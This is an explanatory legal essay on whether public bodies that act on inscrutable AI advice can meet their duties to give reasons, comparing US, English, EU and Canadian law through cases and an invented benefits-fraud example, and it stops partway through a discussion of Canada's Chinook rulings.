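# Can public decisions based on inscrutable AI advice satisfy legal duties to give reasons?

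## What duties to give reasons require, and why some AI advice cannot be explained

A duty to give reasons is a legal obligation on a public body to state why it decided as it did. Most legal systems have some version of it, and it applies to everyday government decisions such as refusing a visa, ruling on a planning application or stopping a benefit. Legislators and judges designed these duties for human officials, whom a claimant or a court could ask to explain their decisions. Officials now also act on recommendations from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some of these systems give inscrutable advice, meaning that nobody, including the engineers, can explain why the system made a given recommendation.

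Whether a public body may lawfully act on inscrutable advice depends on what the duty to give reasons requires, which differs between jurisdictions. Even a lawful decision may not give people good grounds to accept it as democratically legitimate if nobody affected by it can assess it. The practice is spreading. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a UK Supreme Court justice to government lawyers, reports that 70 per cent of the UK government bodies surveyed by the National Audit Office in 2024 were piloting or planning to use AI.

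### Judicial review

In judicial review, a court examines whether a public decision was lawful, usually without deciding the merits afresh. A judge who reviews a refused housing application, for example, does not decide whether the applicant should have had the flat. In England, according to Sales, the judge asks whether the body stayed within its legal powers, followed a fair procedure, took account of the right considerations and no others, and reached a result that a reasonable decision maker could have reached. If the body fails on any of these points, the court normally sends the matter back to it. According to *The Standard of Review* (2019), by staff of the Supreme Court of Canada, the body may then reach the same result again or a different one.

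American judges are similarly restrained. Bolinder (2026) writes that courts should not substitute their own judgment for the agency's, even where the agency's action seems unwise. Bolinder adds that this deference covers only the second step of the inquiry. A US court must first decide for itself whether Congress gave the agency the authority it used, and even a good explanation cannot make up for missing authority.

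English judges also decide judicial review cases mostly on written evidence. They ordinarily hear no witnesses and order no disclosure of documents. They rely on the duty of candour, which requires the public body to explain to the court all the facts relevant to the issues. A judge therefore sees the decision largely through the body's own account, which is one reason the quality of that account matters so much.

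### What reasons are for

A duty to give reasons can affect a decision before anyone reads them. An official who has to write down why she is refusing a claim must first find out whether she can explain the refusal. In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), now the leading Canadian case on judicial review, the Supreme Court of Canada borrowed a judge's phrase for this effect, the "discipline of reasons", meaning that drafting reasons pushes decision makers to examine their own thinking more carefully. The effect is probably real, but it does not always improve decisions. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) cites research in which the need to explain changed people's choices for the worse as well as for the better. The effect also depends on the writer having some reasoning of her own to examine.

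The person affected needs reasons for a different purpose, to work out whether to object and what to say. In English law, the House of Lords made this point most forcefully in *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex p. Doody* (1993). Four men were serving life sentences for murder, and the Home Secretary had fixed the minimum period each would serve as punishment before being considered for release. The men could deduce these periods from the dates of their first parole reviews (15 years, not more than 20, 12 and 11), but they could not deduce the reasons for them. Lord Mustill, who gave the only full speech, held that each man was entitled to know the reasons, because without them a prisoner could not correct a factual mistake, contest an opinion or argue against a policy that had counted against him.

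Courts need the same information to review decisions. A prisoner who knew only the facts of his offence and the length of the term had, in Lord Mustill's words, "virtually no means" of finding out whether the decision had gone wrong, and a judge would have been no better able to tell. When the UK Supreme Court returned to *Doody* in *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), it treated the need to expose reviewable errors as a main justification for the duty to give reasons.

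Giving reasons also shows respect for the person, which can mean two things. The first is psychological. People who receive reasons are more likely to feel that officials treated them fairly, and so to accept the outcome. Administrative Law Matters' *Administrative Law Values IV* links that claim to dignity and autonomy, but a polite letter that explains little might produce the same feeling. The second is that the state owes a justification to the people its decisions affect. In *Vavilov* the Canadian judges wrote that public bodies must justify their use of power "not in the abstract, but to the individuals subject to it". Lord Mustill was wary of talk about prisoners' rights and asked only whether it was fair to give no reasons, but his description of the prisoner's position comes close to the Canadian idea. He wrote "The distant oracle has spoken, and that is that" about a prisoner who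 never meets the minister, cannot follow the minister's thinking, and receives a date without explanation.

A person's view of inscrutable advice probably depends on which of these purposes she puts first. If reasons exist mainly to catch errors, a method that catches more errors could in principle replace reasons. Someone who thinks the state owes each individual an explanation will not accept that substitute.

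Giving reasons is also a burden, and no legal system requires it for every decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of hospitals, where newly qualified doctors explain their decisions to senior colleagues but experienced doctors do not, because they make fewer mistakes and have less time to spare. They find that society tends to insist on an explanation when the decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, when learning that it was wrong would be useful, and when there are some grounds to suspect an error. English judges have worried about the burden too. In *Oakley v South Cambridgeshire District Council*, a 2017 planning case, Philip Sales, the Court of Appeal judge who later gave the lecture on AI, agreed that the council owed reasons but feared that such duties might deter public-spirited volunteers from serving on councils.

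### The legal sources

**United States.** Federal agencies' duty to give reasons comes mainly from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. The states, which run many benefit programmes, have their own procedure acts. Under section 706(2)(A) of the APA, a court must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise not in accordance with law. Judges inferred a duty to explain from this standard, although it does not mention reasons. McKarcher (2012) recounts that in *Burlington Truck Lines v. United States* (1962) the Supreme Court read the standard as requiring a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". Section 555(e) also requires agencies to state their grounds briefly when they deny a written request, unless the denial explains itself or affirms an earlier one.

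The US Supreme Court turned the 1962 formula into a demanding test in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), which requires an agency to examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation that connects the facts to its choice. Pierce (2026), in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, calls the decision the famous modern statement of a duty that American courts have applied for more than a century.

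The case concerned a federal road safety rule that required carmakers to fit restraints that protect people without any action on their part, either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. The agency withdrew the rule because most manufacturers planned to fit automatic belts that the occupant could detach, and it doubted that these would raise belt use much. The US Supreme Court found that the agency had ignored a difference between the two kinds of belt. A manual belt does nothing until someone fastens it, whereas a detachable automatic belt keeps working until someone undoes it. The agency had also failed to explain why it did not simply require belts that people could not detach. The court did not order the agency to keep the rule, but sent the matter back because the explanation did not connect the facts to the choice. Four of the nine justices thought the agency's account of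 the detachable belts was good enough, so judges who apply the same test can still disagree about when an explanation passes it.

*State Farm* concerned a rule for a whole industry. An agency that applies a settled policy to one person usually has less to prove. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that US courts presume such a decision is sound unless there is evidence against it, and that the agency need only show it did not decide arbitrarily or at random. How much explanation an individual can expect under the APA is therefore less certain than the language of *State Farm* might suggest.

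**England.** English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, as Lord Mustill accepted in *Doody* and the UK Supreme Court repeated in 2017. Legislation imposes the duty on many bodies, and where it does not, judges may imply one if fairness requires it. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 6 Notes on key cases* describes how Mr Justice Sedley distinguished two kinds of decision in a case about a dental institute and its funding council. Some decisions routinely require reasons because of their nature and their effect on people, while others require them only if something about the particular decision triggers the need. The institute's rating was disappointing but not so odd that it required an explanation, and the institute lost.

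Oxford University Press' *Reasons* describes a case in which the Court of Appeal did require reasons. An appeal board had awarded a prison officer less than half the compensation an employment tribunal would have, without explanation. The court held that the board had to give reasons because it performed a judicial function, its decisions could not be appealed, and nobody could otherwise tell whether the award was lawful.

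*Dover* bears more directly on advice. A council committee gave permission for more than 500 homes, many of them in a protected landscape, against the recommendation of its own planning officers. Environmental impact regulations required the council to state its main reasons, and the court added that the common law, the part of English law that judges have developed through cases, would have required this too. Where a duty exists, the reasons must leave no genuine doubt about what the body decided and why, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's note *Public bodies reasoning must leave no room for genuine doubt* (2018). The Dover committee had relied on screening to limit the damage to the landscape, although its officers had called landscaping "largely ineffective". It never explained why it disagreed with them, and the court quashed the permission.

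In *Dover*, the court reasoned that when a committee follows its officers' advice, the public can usually find the reasons in the officers' report. The committee in that case disagreed with the report, so the public had nothing from which to infer its reasons. English law thus allows a decision maker to rely on an adviser's reasons, but only if the adviser has given some. This condition is important for AI advice that cannot be explained.

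Critics of the limits on the English duty argue that if reasons exist so that courts can supervise decisions, every reviewable decision should come with them. Daly (2017), in *Case Comment*, pressed this point against *Dover*. The judges had anticipated it, and answered that courts should respect the choices of ministers and Parliament about which decisions need formal reasons, filling gaps only where the case for doing so is particularly strong. They also stressed that the argument concerned disclosure, since a planning authority must have rational grounds for its decision whether or not it has to publish them. HSF Kramer's *Court of Appeal reconsiders the duty to provide reasons* (2017) described English law as moving towards requiring reasons unless there is good cause to withhold them, and a decision that stops someone's income seems a strong candidate for that requirement.

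**European Union.** The main sources are Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which requires legal acts to "state the reasons on which they are based", and Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, whose right to good administration includes "the obligation of the administration to give reasons for ...". The Court of Justice has long held, for instance in *Commission v Sytraval* (1998), that a statement of reasons must show the institution's reasoning clearly enough for the people concerned to learn why it acted and for the court to review the act.

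Article 41 applies to the EU's own institutions, bodies, offices and agencies, so its wording does not cover a national benefits office. However, the Court of Justice treats good administration as a general principle that national authorities must respect when they apply EU law. In other cases, the member states' own law governs. Several member states have an established term for the duty to give reasons (*Begründung* in German, *motivation* in French and *begrundelse* in Danish), but the reasons given in practice can be brief. *Thoughts on the Black Box* (Slosser, 2022) describes a typical letter refusing a social benefit, which contains standard text with the applicable rules, a sentence saying that the applicant's information did not meet the criteria, and instructions for reapplying or appealing.

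**Canada.** *Vavilov* arose when an official cancelled the citizenship of a man born in Toronto to Russian spies. The judges used the case to restate how Canadian courts review public decisions. In most cases a court asks whether the decision was reasonable, meaning that it shows "justification, transparency and intelligibility". The court first reads the public body's reasons and tries to follow its reasoning from the evidence and law to the result. It then asks whether that reasoning is coherent and respects the facts and law that bind the body. The court must not start from its own preferred answer and measure the decision against that.

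Some Canadian decisions need no reasons. Where the law does require them, the Supreme Court of Canada held that the public body must itself justify its decision to the people concerned, even if someone else could justify the outcome. A court may therefore set aside a defensible result if the body reached it through flawed reasoning, and ordinarily should not supply better reasons itself. Nor can a body send a person a letter that fails to justify the decision and then defend itself with internal records the person never saw. But reasons need not be perfect, and they may be short, use specialist vocabulary and draw on published policies. The challenger must show a serious flaw, not just a minor misstep. Torys' *Don't Just Do It—justify It!* (2025) confirms that reasonableness remains the default standard.

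In all four systems, judges may consider when a body wrote its reasons as well as what they contain, and they are suspicious of reasons that first appear after a challenge.

### Where opacity comes from

An AI system can be opaque for several reasons, most of which have remedies. Sales names three: someone keeps its workings secret, the people looking at it cannot read code, or its operation is too complex for any human to follow. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, trace the same division to earlier work and extend it to six types. One addition is "unwitting opacity", which arises when nobody thought to record how an organisation built or used a system.

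Secrecy is a legal and commercial problem. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how a system had calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a third party that held the intellectual property. Somebody knows the answer in such a case, so a legislature can require disclosure, an agency can refuse to sign contracts that prevent it, and a court can let the lawyers and experts see the material in confidence. Training and expert evidence can overcome a lack of technical literacy, though they cost money, and better records would deal with most unwitting opacity.

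Intrinsic complexity differs because no one can supply the explanation. In a traditional statistical model, people choose the variables, and the finished model attaches a weight to each. An analyst can say how much late reporting or a recent change of address raised a score. A learning system finds its own patterns. During training, a procedure gradually adjusts a very large number of internal settings until the outputs fit past cases well. No single setting need correspond to a fact about a claimant, and a feature that raises the score in one combination may lower it in another. Even if the agency published every setting and every step of the arithmetic, this would show how the system calculated the score but not why the claim looked suspicious.

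So only this last kind of opacity, intrinsic complexity, tests the duty to give reasons itself. When a system is secret, the legal question is who must reveal what, but when it is intrinsically complex, the public body may be willing to explain and still have no explanation to give. The three kinds often occur together, and a public body may blame complexity when a contract is the real obstacle. Many tools in public use are simple enough to explain in full. Developers can also attach explanations to the outputs of complex systems, though experiments are needed to establish how accurate those explanations are.

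Doshi-Velez and colleagues distinguish an account of the rules a system follows in general from an explanation of one decision. The general account supplies system-level reasons, which are reasons for relying on the system at all, such as its purpose, design and accuracy in tests. The explanation of one decision supplies case-level reasons, which are reasons why this person received this decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose that a case-level explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing some factor would have changed the result, and why two similar cases came out differently. When a system is inscrutable because it is intrinsically complex, a public body can still give system-level reasons but may be unable to give case-level ones.

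### Advice to an official, and what the advice contains

An AI system may take a decision by itself, or it may advise an official who then decides. Cobbe and colleagues call both automated decision-making, but lawyers often have to separate them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, applies stricter rules to decisions that are solely automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. In England, a fully automated decision raises the prior question of whether the body has the power to decide that way, since Parliament usually gave the power to a person. Sales suggests that this may not be a significant issue where the system merely assists an official who actively decides.

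When an official makes a decision on the advice of an AI system, the law can require her to give reasons for that decision. Both the system's recommendation and her choice to follow it then need explaining. She may be able to explain her choice without being able to explain the recommendation. Whether she can depends heavily on what the advice contained.

In an invented example, Ms K. receives payments from a benefits agency. The agency uses a model trained on past investigations to give every claim a fraud score between 0 and 1, and the model flags claims that score above 0.75. Ms K.'s claim scores 0.81, and an official sees the flag and suspends her payments. In tests of the model, 85 of every 100 flagged claims proved wrongful. Nobody at the agency or at the company that built the model can say what in Ms K.'s file produced her score.

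Her official has received a bare prediction, meaning only a score or label, with no fact or argument that an official could check. The figure of 85 in 100 is informative, but only about flagged claims as a group. Another 15 of every 100 people the model flags have done nothing wrong, and the score does not show whether Ms K. is one of them. Her score of 0.81 also does not mean that she is 81 per cent likely to be a fraudster, unless somebody has tested the scale for that. The agency can explain why it bought the model and how well the model performs, but it cannot tell Ms K. which factors mattered most, whether a different entry on her form would have kept her under the cut-off, or why someone with a similar file scored 0.70.

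Ms K. is in a similar position to the prisoners in *Doody*, who knew the number of years but not the reasons for it. The Home Secretary, though, had reasons and was withholding them. If Ms K. writes back to say that she is innocent, she has no specific allegation to answer. The official cannot adopt the adviser's reasons, as the Dover committee might have done if it had followed its officers, because the advice in her case contains none.

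In the second version, the only change is that the system gives no score and instead points the official to a bank account in Ms K.'s name that she did not declare. The account is a checkable ground, meaning a fact or argument found by an AI system that an official can verify without knowing how the system found it. The official can ask the bank whether the account exists, whether it is Ms K.'s and how much it holds, and can check whether the rules required her to declare it. If the official finds that they did, the suspension letter can cite the account and the rule. Ms K. can reply that the money belongs to her mother or that the balance is below the limit, and a court can follow the exchange without an expert on machine learning.

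The system is equally complex in both versions, but they differ in how much the decision still depends on it after the official has done her checks. The decision depends entirely on the system when it gives a score, and hardly at all when it reports an account. The second version still does not explain why the system picked out Ms K.'s account rather than somebody else's. If the system searched the affairs of some groups more closely than others, the pattern of suspensions could be unfair even if every reported account were genuine, and an official who checks one account at a time would not notice.

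## The case that evidence of a system's reliability is reason enough

Ms K.'s agency can describe its fraud model and report how the model performed in tests, but it cannot explain why her claim scored 0.81. Coglianese and Lehr (2019), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, argue that under US law an agency can usually meet its duty to give reasons without explaining individual outputs, as long as it explains what the system is for, how its designers built it, what data it uses and how accurate it has proved. Coglianese, who teaches law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, has restated this position several times, most recently in 2026.

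Coglianese and Lehr argue from the hardest case, a system that makes decisions by itself. When an official only takes a system's output into account, they expect the agency to have another explanation. Ms K.'s official has none, because she had only the score, so the argument about full automation has to cover that official's decision too.

### Seeing what the government does and knowing why

Coglianese and Lehr distinguish two kinds of transparency that people may want from government. "Fishbowl transparency" is the public's ability to see what officials are doing, for example by attending meetings or requesting documents under the US Freedom of Information Act. "Reasoned transparency" means that the government explains why it acted, which an agency could fail to do even if it published every file it holds.

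Coglianese and Lehr think agencies can usually resolve disputes over trade secrets, which mostly concern fishbowl transparency, but they accept that secrecy can also leave an agency without adequate reasons. In 2017 a federal court in Texas let nine Houston teachers take a due process claim to a jury because they could lose their jobs over performance scores that came from a contractor's secret software and that they could not check.

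To isolate the problem of inscrutability, Coglianese and Lehr imagine an agency that discloses everything about its system, including the source code, the training data and the objective function (the quantity the designers set the system to optimise). The system's results would still be inscrutable, but they think a US agency could almost certainly still use it, because American law has never required complete explanations.

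The information an agency must supply depends on the source of its duty to give reasons. When a US public body takes away a person's benefit, constitutional due process generally entitles that person to notice, a chance to respond and some statement of reasons. Coglianese and Lehr say the agency should state what the system predicts and optimises, and how often it was wrong on test cases. They say it should also show the person the data it holds about her, so that she can correct them, and confirm that the system ran properly in her case.

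US judges decide how much procedure is due by weighing the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrong decision and the cost of more procedure. An accurate system reduces both the risk and the cost, so Coglianese and Lehr expect it to pass this test. But judges also ask how much an extra safeguard would help, and a phone call to Ms K. before the suspension might help a good deal.

They think an agency will usually satisfy the APA's arbitrary-and-capricious standard if it shows that the system serves a lawful purpose, that it works, and that staff use it as intended. The agency must also defend its design choices. Ms K.'s agency would have to justify its cut-off of 0.75, since a higher one would probably suspend fewer innocent people and miss more fraud.

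*Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) compares an inscrutable AI system to a thermometer. An inspector who fines a company for storing perishable food too warm has to show that her thermometer reads accurately, but not explain how it works. Coglianese asks agencies for the same kind of proof, and suggests they show that a system does at least as well as the process it replaces. He also thinks automation could make agencies more faithful to legislation, because designers must state a goal precisely before a system can pursue it, and thousands of officials no longer apply it in their own ways. He concedes that an automated state might lack empathy, and wants people to still be able to speak to a human.

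The thermometer example is a good reply to anyone who thinks officials must understand all their instruments, but it applies less well to Ms K.'s case. The temperature of the food is itself the breach, and the company can measure it again with another thermometer. A fraud score estimates what an investigation would find, and Ms K. has no second instrument to check it with.

### Judges' deference to technical predictions

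The main legal support for the view is *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that certain nuclear wastes, once sealed underground, would never leak, so long-term storage would not count against any power plant. The commission admitted it could not be sure of this. An appeals court struck the rule down because it kept that uncertainty out of individual licensing decisions, and the US Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice O'Connor wrote that the commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", and that a court examining such a determination must generally be "at its most deferential".

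The 2024 ruling in *Loper Bright* ended judges' deference to agencies on the meaning of unclear statutes, which is a separate matter from scientific prediction. *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright* (Hammond, 2024) connects the ruling with comparative competence, the idea that agencies are better placed than judges to assess scientific and technical matters. Coglianese doubts that judges will feel more confident about second-guessing agencies as their techniques become more complex.

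Lower courts have followed the same approach. In *Alaska v. Lubchenco* (2011), Alaska challenged a federal decision to list the beluga whales of Cook Inlet as endangered. The fisheries service had relied on a statistical model that estimated a 26 per cent risk of extinction within 100 years, and Alaska complained that the service had not explained why it preferred this model to 30 alternatives. The judge upheld the listing, partly because nobody had proposed a more accurate method. Coglianese and Lehr point out that the judge relied on independent scientific review and on how well the model predicted, and did not ask why it performed well.

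Neither ruling helps the defenders as much as O'Connor's phrase suggests. The judges deferred to a prediction whose grounds they could read, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had published its reasons for expecting no leaks, such as the tendency of salt deposits to close up after some kinds of intrusion. O'Connor also relied on the limited purpose of the no-leak assumption and on the caution built into the commission's other estimates. She contrasted the commission's prediction with "simple findings of fact", and whether Ms K. broke the benefit rules looks more like one of those. The commission's rule was also a general one about effects that were much the same for every plant, whereas a decision about Ms K. should depend on what she did.

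### The drug-detection dog

*Florida v. Harris* (2013) is a closer parallel, because the police acted against one person on a signal nobody could explain. In 2006 a sheriff's officer in Florida stopped Clayton Harris's truck over an expired number plate and led Aldo, a German shepherd, around it. At the driver's door, Aldo signalled that he smelled drugs. He was trained to detect five drugs, and nobody could say which of them he had smelled, or whether he had smelled only the trace of a drug no longer there. The officer searched the truck and found none of the five, but he found ingredients for making methamphetamine.

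To search the truck, the officer needed probable cause, which requires only a fair probability of finding contraband or evidence of a crime. The Florida Supreme Court held that the state had to produce a range of evidence of Aldo's reliability, including records of his performance on patrol. The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Kagan wrote that a dog's satisfactory performance in certification or training can be enough to trust its alert, unless other evidence undermines it. She considered controlled tests better evidence than patrol records because testers know where the drugs are, whereas drugs that a dog misses on patrol usually go undiscovered. According to his training logs, Aldo had always found the hidden drugs.

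US judges will therefore accept a tested but unexplained signal as a ground for acting against a particular person. How far this helps Ms K.'s agency depends on what it does with the signal. Probable cause only permitted the officer to look inside the truck, and the search then showed what was there. By analogy, a score of 0.81 might justify an investigation of Ms K.'s claim, but her agency stopped the payments without investigating.

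The tests behind the two signals also differ. A dog's trainers know the right answer because they hid the drugs. Ms K.'s agency has only the outcomes of past investigations, which show what investigators concluded about the people they chose to investigate and reveal little about anyone else. Aldo was also trained to react to the smell of the drugs themselves, whereas a fraud model reacts to similarities between one person's file and other people's. Even for dogs, the value of a good test record can vary, because the field has no standard training or testing, as the UNC School of Government's *Alert by a Trained or Certified Drug Dog Normally Provides Probable Cause* points out.

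Kagan also insisted that defendants must be able to challenge the evidence from the dog. They may cross-examine the officer, call their own experts, or argue that the training was too lax, that the officer cued the dog, or that the conditions were unfamiliar. An agency that relies on *Harris* should accept equivalent challenges to its model and to the particular score.

### What Ms K. would learn from the agency's letter

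If the agency followed Coglianese and Lehr's advice in full, it would write to Ms K. that it suspends payments on claims that are probably wrongful, that it identifies them with a model trained on past investigations, and that 85 of every 100 flagged claims proved wrongful in tests. It would also give her score and the cut-off, confirm that the model ran correctly, list the data about her that the model used, and explain how to appeal.

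This would be more informative than the standard text that many claimants receive today. If the list still shows a second adult at her address who moved out last year, Ms K. can correct the entry and ask the agency to rerun the model. But if every entry is right and she is honest, she can reply only that she must be one of the other 15.

The model's precision is the share of flagged claims that prove wrongful. With a precision of 85 per cent, an agency that suspends 10,000 people should expect to be wrong about 1,500 of them. Defenders would compare this with the results of officials working alone. If those officials picked 10,000 claims and were right about 70 per cent, they would wrongly suspend 3,000 people, twice as many. That is a strong argument for preferring the model to unaided officials, but it does not justify suspending people before checking, since the agency could use the same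 flags to decide whom to investigate. It would then wrongly suspend fewer people, although it would spend more on staff and pay some fraudsters for longer.

Errors can also fall more heavily on one group than an overall figure suggests. Suppose 8,000 of the suspended people have regular wages and the model is correct for 90 per cent of them, while 2,000 have irregular earnings and it is correct for 65 per cent. The agency makes 800 mistakes in the larger group and 700 in the smaller one, which still comes to 1,500. But a suspended person with irregular earnings has a 35 per cent chance of being innocent, so the 85 per cent figure in her letter would mislead her.

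### Reasons about the system and reasons about the person

Even a perfectly reported accuracy figure does not show why the agency acted against this claimant. Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023), in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, imagine an official who refuses someone a benefit and, when asked why, explains only who appointed her, under which law, and how she guards against bias. Even if all of this is true, the applicant still does not know the reason for the refusal. They think that information about an algorithm's design leaves people in the same position, and that a state which respects someone as a rational agent must explain why it used its power against that person in particular.

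The comparison is a little unfair to Coglianese and Lehr, who also require evidence of accuracy. An official who could prove she was right 85 per cent of the time would give the applicant some grounds to believe the refusal was correct, but she still would not have explained why she refused the application.

Defenders can answer that agencies sometimes act properly on second-order reasons, which are reasons for deciding in a certain way when direct reasons for the outcome are missing. For example, an agency facing real scientific uncertainty may choose the cautious option. Sarid and Ben-Zvi reply that in such cases the direct reasons have run out, whereas an accurate fraud model is useful because something in the data does indicate fraud. The agency acts on that information without being able to tell the person what it is. They regard this as a drawback that greater accuracy or speed may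 justify, and think the practice is easier to defend if legislation expressly authorises the tool.

The legal version of the objection is that most of the defenders' best cases concern general decisions. *State Farm*, *Baltimore Gas* and the whale case dealt with an industry, a class of power plants and an animal population, and in such cases describing the method and its results comes close to giving the reason for the decision. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, argues that administrative law also expects officials to judge people individually, by criteria announced in advance. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about ending welfare payments, the US Supreme Court held that whoever makes such a decision should state the reasons and evidence behind it. Coglianese and Lehr quote this passage but respond that the statement need not be a formal opinion. They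 are right, but none of the rulings they discuss settles whether a score, with evidence that such scores are usually right, counts as a reason.

Accuracy also cannot show that a system reached its results lawfully. The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (2026) points to the American rule that agencies may not rely on factors Congress did not intend them to consider. A model could be right 85 per cent of the time while relying on such a factor.

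### When tested accuracy stops holding

A learned model may fail when conditions change, whereas a good thermometer works as well in one warehouse as in another. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) describes an image classifier that can mistake a dog for a wolf because there is snow in the picture. Such a system could do very well on test photographs in which only the wolves stand in snow, and then fail on dogs photographed in snow.

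Precision can fall even if the model distinguishes wrongful claims from honest ones as well as before. Suppose the agency's 10,000 flags came from 200,000 claims, of which 12,000 were wrongful. The model caught 8,500 of those and wrongly flagged 1,500 of the 188,000 honest claims. If only 6,000 of the next 200,000 claims are wrongful, and the model catches the same share of them and wrongly flags the same share of honest claims, it will flag about 4,250 wrongful claims and 1,550 honest ones. Its precision will drop from 85 to about 73 per cent. Unless the agency repeats its tests, it will go on telling people that 15 in 100 flags are mistaken when the true number is about 27. An update from the supplier could change the figures just as much in less time.

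Defenders accept that agencies must test their systems properly. Coglianese expects agencies to audit and validate them, and Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, advise administrators to ask beforehand whether a tool is likely to outperform current practice. It is less clear who would make agencies test. Coglianese and Lehr themselves note that US courts usually accept an agency's decision not to validate a model. For evidence of reliability to replace explanation, judges would have to examine that evidence more strictly than they have tended to. Courts' deference to agencies, which supports the defenders' case, makes stricter review less likely.

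### Language models and one-off questions

Because agencies now also use language models, which produce a fluent answer to almost any question, Coglianese has said more about what counts as evidence of reliability. In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law* (2026), he argues that the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not lawfully lower the national limit for ozone from 70 to 60 parts per billion simply because ChatGPT recommended it. An agency can measure how often a tool succeeds at a recurring task, but the EPA sets essentially one national standard per pollutant, so there is no success rate to measure. EPA officials would have to compare the alternatives and their consequences, as they do now.

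Coglianese makes a stronger claim than before about tools that agencies can validate. He writes that an agency would almost certainly be acting arbitrarily if it deliberately ignored a tool proven to outperform its staff. *Baltimore Gas* and *Harris* allow officials to rely on expert predictions and tested signals but do not require them to.

Some uses of language models would be easy to validate. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether public comments support or oppose a proposed rule, and staff could check its work by reading a sample. By contrast, *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes how staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, asked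 ChatGPT whether humanities grants related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). They adopted its answers wholesale and cancelled more than 1,400 grants. A federal court found the cancellations unconstitutional in May 2026, but on free speech and equal protection grounds, so the ruling does not settle how much testing would have been enough.

Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals is harder to classify. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale 2025) reports that a language model would read the hearing transcripts and evidence and recommend a ruling, with its own analysis, for a human referee to approve or revise. The state hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. Appeals are frequent enough to measure the system's reliability, but the easiest measure is how often referees approve its drafts, and a referee with five minutes may approve a wrong one.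 A better measure would not satisfy Pasquale either. He accepts automated decisions in simple, low-stakes matters such as fishing licences, but thinks that in most others a responsible person must actually consider the case, however accurate the system is.

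## The case that the official's own reasons are enough

Ms K.'s agency has to rely on evidence about its model because the official in her case has only the score. An official who can state her own grounds has a simpler defence, because the AI only advised her and the law requires reasons from the person who decides. If her reasons are adequate, it does not matter whether the idea came from a colleague, an anonymous letter or a machine that nobody understands.

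Officials have long worked this way. A tax inspector may open a file on a hunch or after a spiteful neighbour's phone call. If she then finds undeclared income, a court will not normally ask her to justify opening the file.

### Discovery and justification

The view depends on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrived at an idea and what supports it. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach named these the context of discovery and the context of justification. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, for example, said a goddess gave him formulas in dreams. Other mathematicians accepted the formulas they could prove and rejected some of his claims about prime numbers, which were false. The dreams did not affect either judgment, because a reader can check a proof without knowing what inspired it.

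Under this distinction, an AI system's advice to government is part of discovery, and the official's stated grounds are the justification. Inscrutable advice is then harmless as long as people can check those grounds.

But an official's reasons are rarely as conclusive as a proof. Other facts in the file usually count against the result, so the reader has to trust that the official weighed those too. Whether a decision is lawful also depends to some extent on how the official reached it. An official who refuses a licence out of personal spite generally acts unlawfully, even if her letter cites a respectable ground.

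### What Chinook does

The Federal Court of Canada came close to adopting this view in a series of cases about Chinook, a tool that visa officers use to process applications to visit, study or work in Canada. Chinook dates from 2018 and runs on Microsoft Excel. One part displays information from the immigration department's main database, such as age and marital status, in columns. Another offers ready-made reasons for refusal, which the officer can adapt to the applicant.

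Karas and Asadi (2026) report in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* that, according to the government, Chinook does not use AI to make decisions or recommend outcomes. The department does use AI elsewhere. In a June 2023 statement on openparliament.ca, the government said that AI tools identify routine applications in some programmes and can approve an applicant's eligibility, but that only an officer can refuse an application.

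The Chinook cases are only indirect evidence about inscrutable advice, because the officers received a spreadsheet and some stock sentences, while Ms K.'s official received a score that nobody could explain.

### The first four rulings

Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian citizen, applied for a permit to start a business in Canada installing and servicing lifts and escalators. An officer refused the application. Haghshenas's business plan projected first-year profits of more than $540,000 without evidence of any clients, and it budgeted for an office but not a warehouse.

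In *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Haghshenas argued that AI had produced the decision to refuse his application, and that the decision could not be considered reasonable until the government explained how machine learning had replaced human input. Justice Brown agreed that the decision had input "assembled by artificial intelligence" but held that this was irrelevant because an officer had made the decision. He upheld the refusal, reasoning that the court had to examine the record and the decision, and that treating the use of AI as decisive "would elevate process over substance".

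The judge's remark about AI is not reliable evidence of how Chinook works. Prehar, in *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, points out that nobody had briefed the judge on this and that the government had not contested the applicant's description. That arguably makes the ruling more useful to defenders of the view, since the judge assumed that AI had contributed and still upheld the refusal. The officer's grounds also suit the argument, because anyone who reads the business plan can see whether it names a client.

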